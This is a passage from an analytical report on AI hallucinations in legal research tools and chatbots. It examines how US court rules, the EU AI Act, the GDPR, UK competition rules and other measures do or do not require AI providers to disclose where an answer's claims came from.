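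All three products already disclosed their sources by listing the documents they had retrieved, but some answers misreported those documents. The lists helped the researchers look for causes. They judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and that faulty reasoning about the text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. They could not determine what caused individual errors, because the products did not show which passages had reached the model.

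Westlaw's product occasionally stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which appeared only in the list of search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would mean that it omitted the citations readers most needed to check.

### What the vendors objected to, and newer evidence

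The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main AI product. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters replied that Practical Law was not intended for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted a company claim about the Westlaw product as if it applied to the one they tested. These criticisms were fair, but the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw product three times and Thomson Reuters had refused. It granted access after the study came out, and the Westlaw product then had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal tools.

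Thomson Reuters then said its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The two figures are hard to compare because the Stanford questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues state that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. Their 42% also excludes answers that were only incomplete. Thomson Reuters's figure comes from tests the company ran on its own product.

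In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Mike Dahn (2024), who runs product management for Westlaw, objected to the word "hallucination" because many people understand it to mean only fabrication. He prefers "errors". He has a point about how people use the term, though the vendors' advertising had benefited from the same ambiguity. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin reviewed legal technology companies' claims over the years in June 2026 and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

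The Stanford percentages describe products from the spring of 2024. Both the products and their models have changed a great deal since, so the percentages are not error rates for 2026. Hicks reports that Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, more recently used real court records to test briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. That test covers a different task, so it can't show how far the 17% to 33% has fallen, but it suggests that a check for fake cases would miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

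### The filer's duty to verify

American courts have mostly responded to invented citations by applying old rules to whoever signs the document. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a person who files a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule also applies to people without lawyers.

A committee of Fifth Circuit judges proposed that filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court dropped the proposal after thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, many of them arguing that lawyers already had to file accurate papers. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) defended that choice and applied the existing rules to Heather Hersh, whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations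 and five other serious misstatements.

Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the court asked which ones, she named several free legal databases and two AI products. The judges checked the databases' summaries of the cases and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, though they did not identify the tool, and fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

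Hersh had a duty to check the text wherever it came from, but its origin mattered a great deal to whether she had told the truth afterward. A saved record of what the tools had retrieved and written could have spared the judges much of their search. The Ninth Circuit has since told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court immediately and "disclose its source", in *Lnu v. Blanche*, as quoted by Vaquill.

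In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit judges wrote that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit to courts", whatever tools they use. Checking the propositions would catch misstated holdings like Howe's, not just invented cases like Schwartz's. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal by Shay Elbaum to make filers attach copies of any unpublished decisions they cite. That would force filers to look for the decisions, although the lawyers in *Mata* submitted invented excerpts when ordered to provide copies.

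### Does this duty make source disclosure unnecessary?

If a filer must check every citation whatever tool produced it, a source disclosure seems to add nothing. A lawyer who opens *Washington* will discover the misstatement whether the model misread the decision or answered without it, and failing to open it breaks the rules either way. Disclosure could do harm if people took "retrieved from Westlaw" as permission to skip the check. Howe used a product from a company lawyers have trusted for decades, and listing the retrieved documents did not make the answers in the Stanford test reliable.

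The argument works best for lawyers, who have training, access to databases and a license they could lose. Even for them, it identifies who must check an answer but doesn't make the checking easier. Magesh and colleagues point out that verifying every proposition by hand uses up much of the time the tools are supposed to save. The American Bar Association's guidance, quoted by Vaquill, says the right level of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Lawyers can't adjust their checking to a tool if its maker doesn't tell them how the tool produced the answer.

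People without lawyers are the larger group in the American data, and they have fewer ways to check. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who observes that they depend on free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer. They can look up a citation for free if they know they should, but the commercial services that show whether a later court has overturned a case require a subscription, and finding the holding in a decision takes skill. A notice that the AI system found no document for a cited case would give them a reason to look it up before filing.

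Such a notice would help most with invented cases, which a free lookup already catches. It would help less with false accounts of real decisions, and Elrod writes that the problem now often takes that form. For those errors, it would be more useful to disclose the passage itself. If CoCounsel had been required to link each quotation to its source, it could not have produced a valid link for any of the three false quotations. The misstated holdings would have been harder to expose, because a link to *Washington* would have worked, and Howe would still have had to read the decision to learn that the increase had been upheld.

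## What does the EU AI Act require providers to disclose?

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its Article 50, which sets transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content, has applied since August 2, 2026. Some duties fall on the provider, which places an AI system on the market under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses the system professionally. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that writes articles with ChatGPT is a deployer. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

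Two documents explain how to comply with Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, interpret the article, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) describes practical measures for marking and labeling such content. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Companies that don't sign must show the authorities by other means that they comply.

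### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission expects a clear notice by the start of the first interaction. A line in the terms of service or a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" isn't enough. In riskier settings, such as legal or health advice, the system will probably have to repeat the notice. Providers can omit the notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, as with a workplace assistant for staff trained to use it. They can also omit it from systems that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public can use them to report offenses.

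The duty can apply to a single question and reply, because they count as an interaction. The guidelines exempt AI search "without generating or modifying content", which describes search that returns only a list of links. Google's AI Overviews generate new text in reply to a query, so they probably need a notice, but the guidelines don't mention them by name.

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, would have learned nothing new from this notice, because he already knew that ChatGPT was an AI tool. His mistake was to think it had searched for the cases it gave him. The guidelines also require a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks about its nature. In the *Walters* case, Frederick Riehl instead asked ChatGPT whether it could read the complaint at his link, so its false "yes" would probably not have broken this rule.

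### Marking the output

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can read, and to give people a means of detecting the mark. The duty applied to new systems from August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains.

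Images and PDF files can carry metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content. The Code (Bontcheva et al.) requires providers that sign it to add both a watermark and digitally signed metadata to such files. Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but software can detect. In one common method, the system slightly favors certain words as it writes, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. A short text has too few words for the pattern to stand out, so the Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

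Many chatbot answers are shorter than that. The invented answer about Tarnwick Valves has 43 words, so its provider could leave it unmarked, including the false sentence about the Hull plant. The exemption depends on what watermarks can currently do. The European Commission's examples of text that falls outside the duty altogether are much shorter, such as single words and image captions.

Under the guidelines, a system that only reproduces or arranges existing content doesn't have to mark it, but an AI-generated summary needs a mark. An ordinary page of search results therefore needs none, while a long enough AI Overview above it does. The Munich judges made a similar distinction when they held that Google was answering in its own words. But the marking requirement doesn't depend on whether the text has any basis in the linked pages, so an accurate summary of a retrieved page and an answer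 produced entirely from memory would carry the same watermark.

Providers that sign the Code must also offer a free tool for detecting their marks. Because text watermarks can give misleading results, Bontcheva and colleagues let providers restrict that part of the tool to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators. An ordinary reader may therefore be unable to check a chatbot answer. The tool can supply its result as a signed, time-stamped file, which could help prove that a disputed text came from a particular company's system. The list of experts is open-ended, but it doesn't mention people whom an answer has defamed, or their lawyers.

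### Labeling deepfakes and public-interest text

Article 50(4) places duties on deployers, who must use labels that people can see or hear without special software. One duty covers deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A false written statement, even a convincing one, is not a deepfake. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical can carry a less intrusive label.

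The other duty covers AI-generated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic developments. It considers text published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, whether at the same time or one after another.

Most chatbot answers fall outside this duty. Under the guidelines, for example, a news summary needs no label if only the user who requested it can see it. Grok's claim about the campaign group Campact was different because anyone could read it on X and it concerned a political group's funding. A similar post today would probably need a label. The guidelines don't settle whether Google's AI Overviews count as published. Google generates them in response to individual searches, but many people who enter the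 same words may see the same text.

Deployers don't have to label public-interest text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance of the text and, at minimum, check its facts. A spell-check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. Editorial control includes "ensuring the trustworthiness of sources". If an AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

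This is the closest the guidelines come to a rule about accuracy, and it applies only to deployers who want to leave out the label. Article 50 doesn't require a website to check the claims in its AI articles if it labels them. If the website does check them, it can leave out the label, and it doesn't have to show readers which sources its reviewers consulted.

There may also be no record for an authority that later asks whether anyone checked a particular article. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories without existing editorial procedures to describe their review process and the staff assigned to it, but not to document each review. The exemption does at least help a person injured by a false article know whom to approach, because the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility must be public.

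### Does Article 50 cover where claims came from?

The wording of Article 50 suggests that providers must disclose whether content is artificial, but not where its claims came from. Most of the detail in the European Commission's guidelines supports this reading. The Commission says the chatbot notice must tell users about the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are dealing with. It says providers don't have to keep "a full provenance chain" recording a text's origin and history. It also excludes an AI agent's web requests and intermediate reasoning from the marking duty, although these records would show whether the system had looked anything up.

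The Code is narrower still. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label for deepfakes and published text is not meant to inform people about "the trustworthiness of the content". They encourage providers to record the name of the AI system, the company and the time of generation, and allow them to add the model's version. These optional details don't identify a source, and they are meant for metadata, which chat text can't carry.

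The final Code makes internal logs optional for providers, whereas the first draft required them "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. Providers that keep logs must limit them to the system's output, and the Code creates no general commitment to retain users' prompts. Such a log could confirm that Google's system wrote the accusations against the Munich publishers, but it would not contain the pages the system retrieved.

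The European Commission's description of what the chatbot notice must contain covers only the fact that the system is artificial, but the notice's purpose could support a broader reading of the duty. The Commission explains that the notice exists to help people avoid relying too heavily on AI and adjust their trust. It rejects a notice such as "this system uses LLMs" if it doesn't explain the system's function or what it means for the user. One could argue that users can't judge how far to trust an answer without knowing whether the system searched for it.

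A passage on AI agents comes closer to source disclosure. Agents should identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, including when they rely on other AI systems' output. A user might then learn that an AI was involved at that step, but the passage doesn't require the agent to name the material it used.

The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could disagree with them. The Act's text gives it little basis for doing so, however, because Articles 50(2) and 50(4) specify what people must be able to learn, which is that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. Providers may disclose more.

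### Instructions and logs for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone might ask it an important question. The category includes tools intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, so a research assistant sold to a court could be high-risk. A similar product sold to a lawyer like Steven Howe, who filed the false quotations in *Farris*, generally would not be.

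These rules don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act moved the main deadline to December 2, 2027, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*. For AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU product rules, the deadline is August 2, 2028 (Tufarelli and La Porta, 2026).

Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain the system's output. For example, the provider of a court's research assistant might report that the tool answered 90% of test questions correctly and did worse when its search found few documents. A judge would learn how often the tool makes mistakes, which Article 50 does not require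 providers to disclose, but not whether a particular answer was wrong.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically during use, so that providers and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the system works. A provider could meet this duty with a log of searches and retrieved pages, but the article doesn't specifically require one for a research assistant. It does require systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features to record which reference database they checked and the input that produced a match. EU law therefore already requires a record of what an AI system consulted, but only for these systems, where a false match could lead police to the wrong person.

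Providers of high-risk systems must also prepare technical documentation under Article 11. It describes the system's design, data and testing, mainly so that authorities can assess whether the system complies. The documentation could explain how a research assistant decides when to search, without recording what the assistant did for any one question.

### Documentation and the training summary

Article 53 requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models, including the models behind the main chatbots, to document how they trained and tested them. On request, they must give this information to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. They must also give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The public receives neither set of documents.

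Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training, the only one of these duties that gives the public any information about where a model's memory came from. Under the Commission's template, they name their main datasets and, for text they collected from the web themselves, the domains that supplied the most content. A large developer must list the top 10% of domains.

The summary of training data reveals very little about where a single claim came from. Suppose someone wanted to know why the assistant wrote that Edith Marlow had designed pumps for the Royal Navy. If the trade magazine's website appeared in the summary, the model might have learned the detail there or from another site that repeated it. If the website didn't appear, it might have been too small for the list. Even a complete list of training documents couldn't settle the question, because the model's parameters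 don't include references to the documents it learned from.

The table applies each duty to the Tarnwick answer, assuming that a user received it from a general chatbot.

| Duty | Who gets the information | What it would reveal about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice, Article 50(1) | The user | An AI wrote it |
| Watermark, Article 50(2) | People with access to the detector | Nothing, because it is under 200 tokens |
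| Public-interest label, Article 50(4) | Readers of published text | Nothing, because only the user can see it |
| Instructions, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Nothing, because the chatbot isn't high-risk |
| Model documentation, Article 53 | The AI Office and companies building on the model | How the developer trained the model in general |
| Training summary, Article 53 | The public | Perhaps that the trade magazine's website was in the training data |

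None of these duties would require a provider to disclose that the revenue figure came from a retrieved page and the detail about the pumps came from memory. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes the rules for general-purpose models as covering documentation and training data, and Article 50 as covering the output that people see. A page that a chatbot retrieves while answering enters the system after training and affects the output without being part of it, so neither set of rules requires the provider to disclose it.

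### Who can enforce the Act?

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, do most of the enforcement of Article 50. The European Commission describes the role of its AI Office as limited. The office is responsible when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large search engine or online platform. Many of the best-known products meet these conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chatbots on their own models, and AI Overviews are part of Google's search engine. The AI Office therefore matters more for these products than the national authorities do.

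Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can investigate and impose a fine, but the complainant doesn't receive the money. The Act contains no general right to compensation. The Munich judges read the provisions in force in May 2026 the same way, and Article 50, which began to apply two months later, did not add a right to damages.

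Two other provisions give people somewhat more. Article 86 will let a person ask for an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This covers decisions such as a refusal of credit, but usually not a false chatbot answer about someone. Article 110 adds the Act to the EU's rules on representative actions, which let approved consumer organizations sue over violations that harm consumers collectively. That could help if a chatbot had misled many users about being human. It would be little use to the Munich publishers, who were suing as businesses over damage to their own reputation.

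An injured person might also try to use the Act through national law. In Germany, for instance, people can claim damages for breach of a statute meant to protect individuals, but courts have yet to settle whether Article 50 is such a statute. Even if it is, the claimant would have to show that the company broke the article and that the violation caused the harm. If a customer avoided Tarnwick because of the Hull sentence, the content of that sentence misled them. The missing AI notice would have caused the loss only if seeing one would have made the customer doubt the sentence.

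A false answer would usually give no grounds to sue under Article 50, because a provider complies by displaying the notice and adding the required watermark. Compliance doesn't protect the provider from other claims. The European Commission writes that a mark or label should not influence whether content is illegal under other laws. If Article 50 had already applied, the Munich publishers would therefore still have needed their defamation claim, and Google could not have used a watermark as a defense.

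## Which other laws and proposals come closest to a duty to disclose sources?

The main AI, data protection and competition rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom, California and China do not require anyone to tell readers whether an answer came from retrieved pages or from model memory. Such a duty could exist elsewhere, since American states have considered hundreds of AI bills since 2025 and many other countries are writing their own rules.

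Several existing rules require something that resembles source disclosure. Depending on the rule, the disclosure may cover what a developer trained its model on, whether AI made a piece of content, where a company got its information about a person, or which web pages a search engine credits for an AI answer.

### What a developer trained its model on

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, including "a high-level summary of the datasets used in the development of the system" (California Legislature, 2024). The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence* lists it as in force since January 1, 2026. Jones Day's *California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models* (2025) counts 12 required items, including the sources and owners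 of the data, its types and the number of data points.

Developers can largely choose how much detail to give. Conventus Law points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing in part that its key terms are too vague.

Like the EU's training summary, the documentation describes datasets, so a developer could comply fully and reveal nothing about any single answer.

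The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records to find out whether it had trained a model on their works. The publisher of the old trade magazine in the Tarnwick example might learn that its articles were in the training data, but not that the sentence about the Navy pumps came from one of them.

### Whether AI made the content

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) has applied since August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) explains that it covers services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in the content they generate, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a public detection tool. The hidden disclosure names the provider, the system and its version, and the time the content was created.

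California's AI Transparency Act can cover companies that make text systems, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. OpenAI must therefore mark a ChatGPT-generated picture of a closed factory, but it doesn't have to mark ChatGPT's written explanation of why the factory closed, even if the explanation is false.

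Lawmakers have already extended the act once and are considering further changes. The extension, BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, will require large online platforms to detect whether the content they distribute carries provenance data in a widely adopted format, starting January 1, 2027.

California's approach has also influenced Europe's. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* includes a statement from Bontcheva and two other chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules. They credit the act with helping them to "define and negotiate" those rules, and describe the two as aligned. A company can now build one marking system for both places.

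China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, also require providers to put a visible label at the beginning, middle or end of AI-written text. Providers must add a hidden label to a file's metadata with their name or code and a reference number for the content. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep a log of who received it for at least six months. A user in China who received the Tarnwick answer would learn that AI wrote it, but not where its claims came from.

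### What signed metadata can record

The best-known format for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA record can list which tool made a file, when, and what edits followed. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs it together with the record, so a later change to either makes the signature check fail. A valid signature identifies who vouched for the record, but the record may have been false when they signed it.

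C2PA also lets a record list a file's "ingredients", including material that served as input to an AI model. A provider that exported the Tarnwick answer as a PDF could in principle list the results announcement and the newspaper report as inputs. Neither California nor China requires such a list. It would be useful evidence of what the system retrieved, but it would apply to the whole document, including the sentence about the Navy pumps, which came from neither page.

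Ordinary chat text can't carry such a record, because copying a sentence into an email copies only its characters. Developers can hide data in the text with invisible characters, but retyping the sentence or running it through a program that strips unusual characters removes the data.

### Where a company got its information about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes much closer to requiring disclosure of where a particular statement came from. Article 15 lets people ask an organization what data it processes about them. If the organization got the data from somewhere other than the person, Article 15(1)(g) entitles the person to "any available information as to their source". The organization normally has one month to reply.

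Suppose a chatbot searched the web and then made a false claim about Edith Marlow. If the provider had kept its logs, Marlow could ask it for the addresses of the pages the chatbot opened. If the chatbot had answered from memory instead, the provider could give her only a general description of the training data. An honest reply would therefore come close to telling her whether the claim was retrieved or came from memory. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the model can ignore the pages it opened, as it did with the founding date.

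But the right is narrow. A provider must hand over only "available" information, so it needn't reconstruct a source it never recorded. The regulation's preamble also accepts general information where an organization can't identify the origin of data because it used several sources. Companies and readers have no such right, so neither Tarnwick Valves nor a customer who read the answer could demand its source. Marlow could if she were alive, but she would first have to find out about an answer that may have appeared in a stranger's private chat.

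Regulators also disagree about whether model memory contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs rather than to the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said the answer depends on the model.

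### The noyb complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints about ChatGPT. It filed the first with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, says this was presumably Max Schrems, noyb's founder. Kalai and colleagues showed that models have trouble learning certain facts, and birthdays are a typical example.

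According to noyb's account in The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying that correction was not possible, and disclosed nothing about the data it had processed, the sources or the recipients. Noyb also says OpenAI could block answers about the complainant only by blocking all information about him. According to CPO Magazine, OpenAI's position is that it can't go into the training data to correct the chatbot's output.

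OpenAI's technical point is plausible, since no single entry in a model's parameters stores a birthday that an engineer could overwrite, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI said nothing about sources. ChatGPT may have made up the wrong date, in which case the truthful answer was that the date had no source. Article 15 works best for organizations that obtain data from one another, and it is harder to apply to a date that a model made up. Still, OpenAI would have given the complainant more information by saying it had no source than it did by refusing.

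The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT invented the crimes but correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his hometown. The true details would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

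Both noyb complaints rely on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organizations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person, and the murder story no longer appears. In noyb's view, this doesn't settle the matter, because the false information may remain in the model. If it does, the story could return whenever ChatGPT answers a question about Holmen without searching, and he would have a direct interest in knowing which answers came from memory.

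A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes probably won't satisfy the accuracy principle. A task force of the European Data Protection Board wrote in May 2024 that such warnings help people avoid misreading the output but are not enough to comply. This is stricter than the Georgia court's position in *Walters*, where OpenAI's warnings helped it win.

The Austrian authority passed the birthday complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in September 2024, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision.

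### Google's duty to credit publishers in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has imposed the rule that most resembles a duty to cite sources. It applies only to Google, which the CMA designated in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in general search. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 3, 2026, requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content "clearly, accurately" in AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar search features. Google must also give users "a clear means to access" the content. It must publish an explanation of how it meets these requirements and how it ensures and measures factuality.

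Google had until December 3, 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), and the duty is scheduled to run until October 2030. It protects anyone in any country who puts content on the web, but only for answers that Google shows to people in the UK. The attribution duty doesn't cover Google's separate Gemini assistant.

The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives two reasons for the duty. Publishers need to trust that Google will credit them before they can decide whether to let it use their pages, and users should be able to "identify and understand what sources informed an AI generated response". The word "informed" suggests that these sources are the pages that shaped the answer.

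The CMA's draft guidance came close to requiring Google to establish which pages caused an answer, because it included a test for content that made a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that such content is inherently difficult to identify and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources to be safe. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and that identifying these sources was technically hard. It removed the test, mainly because it doubted that anyone could identify them reliably.

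In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to explain how it identifies what to attribute and how it monitors accuracy. Google can leave out commercial details if disclosing them might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why.

Shortly before the deadline, Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a guide for website owners on how it chooses links, checks them and handles misattributed content. Schwartz (2026) quotes the guide's account of the process in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*. For an AI Overview, Google first examines its ranked search results and gives the model snippets from them. After writing the response, the model links to the pages that support it, a step Google calls "corroboration".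 Google's systems then decide which of these links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

By this account, the links may omit a page that influenced the answer, and Google could link a remembered claim, such as Tarnwick's founding date, to a page that merely agrees with it. It is up to the CMA to decide whether that counts as accurate attribution. The CMA would find it hard to object to a link to a page that confirms the date, because it has dropped the "significant contribution" test.

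Model memory also weakens the control that the CMA gave publishers. Publishers can now stop Google from training its AI on their pages and from using the pages to write answers, and the CMA expects Google to respect that choice. But under the Interpretative Notes, Google doesn't have to remove content already in its models. If the trade magazine opted out after Google had trained on its archive, an AI Overview could still repeat its report about the Navy pumps without linking to the magazine.

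### What the CMA left out, and how it can enforce the rest

Publishers and others had asked for more. The CMA had itself proposed that Google disclose factuality metrics, which measure how accurate AI answers are. Google objected that these could reveal competitively sensitive information and would be useless to publishers. The CMA dropped the proposal, reasoning that AI answers can't always be accurate, that figures from Google alone would be hard to compare with its rivals' performance, and that nobody had shown Google to be less accurate than comparable services. The difficulty of comparison is a reason to require the same figures from every large provider, which the CMA couldn't do with a rule that binds only Google.

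The CMA also declined to require a dedicated complaints process, because Google's index covers billions of websites and complaints could come from a significant share of them. It pointed to Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but acknowledged that publishers can't see what Google collects through them. A publisher that remains unhappy can withdraw the affected pages. That wouldn't have helped the Munich publishers, because the accusations against them appeared on none of the linked pages. The law firm whose article Google linked could have withdrawn it, but the firm wasn't losing customers.

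Google has to report on its compliance, every six months in the first year. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires it to explain how it assessed its compliance and to give the methods and results of any audits. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking this kind of rule. People who suffer loss from a breach can also sue, which the EU AI Act doesn't generally allow. It is unclear whether a right to sue would help someone defamed by an AI Overview, since the CMA designed the duty mainly to protect publishers.

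### Comparable measures in the EU and Turkey

The EU has no equivalent duty on attribution. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, focusing on whether publishers receive fair payment and can refuse this use without losing their place in search. It also fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest online platforms. That decision concerned nine other Google services, and its findings do not include AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

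Turkey's competition authority acted more quickly. Its interim order of October 8, 2026 requires Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The order also entitles news publishers to non-discriminatory treatment and to terms based on the value of their content. Competition authorities are mostly dealing with a dispute over traffic and money, and accurate citations are a side benefit for readers.

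### Medical software and the basis for a recommendation

One American law gives software makers a reason to show users where advice comes from. Since 2016, software that gives doctors recommendations has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that the doctor can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the doctor doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A maker can still sell software that doesn't meet this condition, but may have to take it through the regulator's process for medical devices.

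The exemption was designed for doctors, who can read a clinical guideline and judge whether it fits the patient. It also leaves open what "basis" means for a language model. If a model recommended a dose from memory and only then found a guideline, the doctor could still use the guideline to check the dose. For most medical purposes, that check probably matters more than how the model produced the recommendation.

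### Proposals for a duty of truth

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a much broader duty. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Many of these errors are subtle, but Wachter and colleagues argue that together they degrade knowledge that science, education and democracy depend on. Defamation law does little about such errors, because most of them harm no particular person.

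Wachter and colleagues looked for existing duties in EU human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and product liability rules, and found only limited ones for particular sectors. They propose requiring providers to reduce careless speech and to align their models more closely with the truth through open, democratic processes. They draw on duties that apply in science, education, archives and libraries, and on a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for autocomplete suggestions linking a businessman to fraud once the company knew about them.

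A duty to be truthful would prohibit different sentences from a duty to disclose sources. The sentence about the Navy pumps is true, so it would comply with a truth duty even though a reader cannot check it. The sentence about the Hull plant would violate a truth duty, but it could carry an accurate disclosure that it drew on two retrieved pages, which might make it more convincing.

The main difficulty with a truth duty is that someone has to decide what is true, which is easy for a founding date but hard for a disputed historical event or a new medical finding. Wachter and colleagues want the public involved, which might make such decisions more legitimate but wouldn't make them quick enough for a system that answers millions of questions a day. In the United States, a general duty would also face a First Amendment objection, because the amendment protects many false statements.

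China's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have required generated content to be true and accurate. Every hallucination would have been a violation, and no developer knew how to eliminate hallucinations. The final rules, in force since August 2023, instead call for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability.

### Narrower proposals

A New York bill introduced in 2025, S934, would require generative AI systems to display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. The bill would require other companies to show the kind of general warning that ChatGPT already displayed in the *Walters* case.

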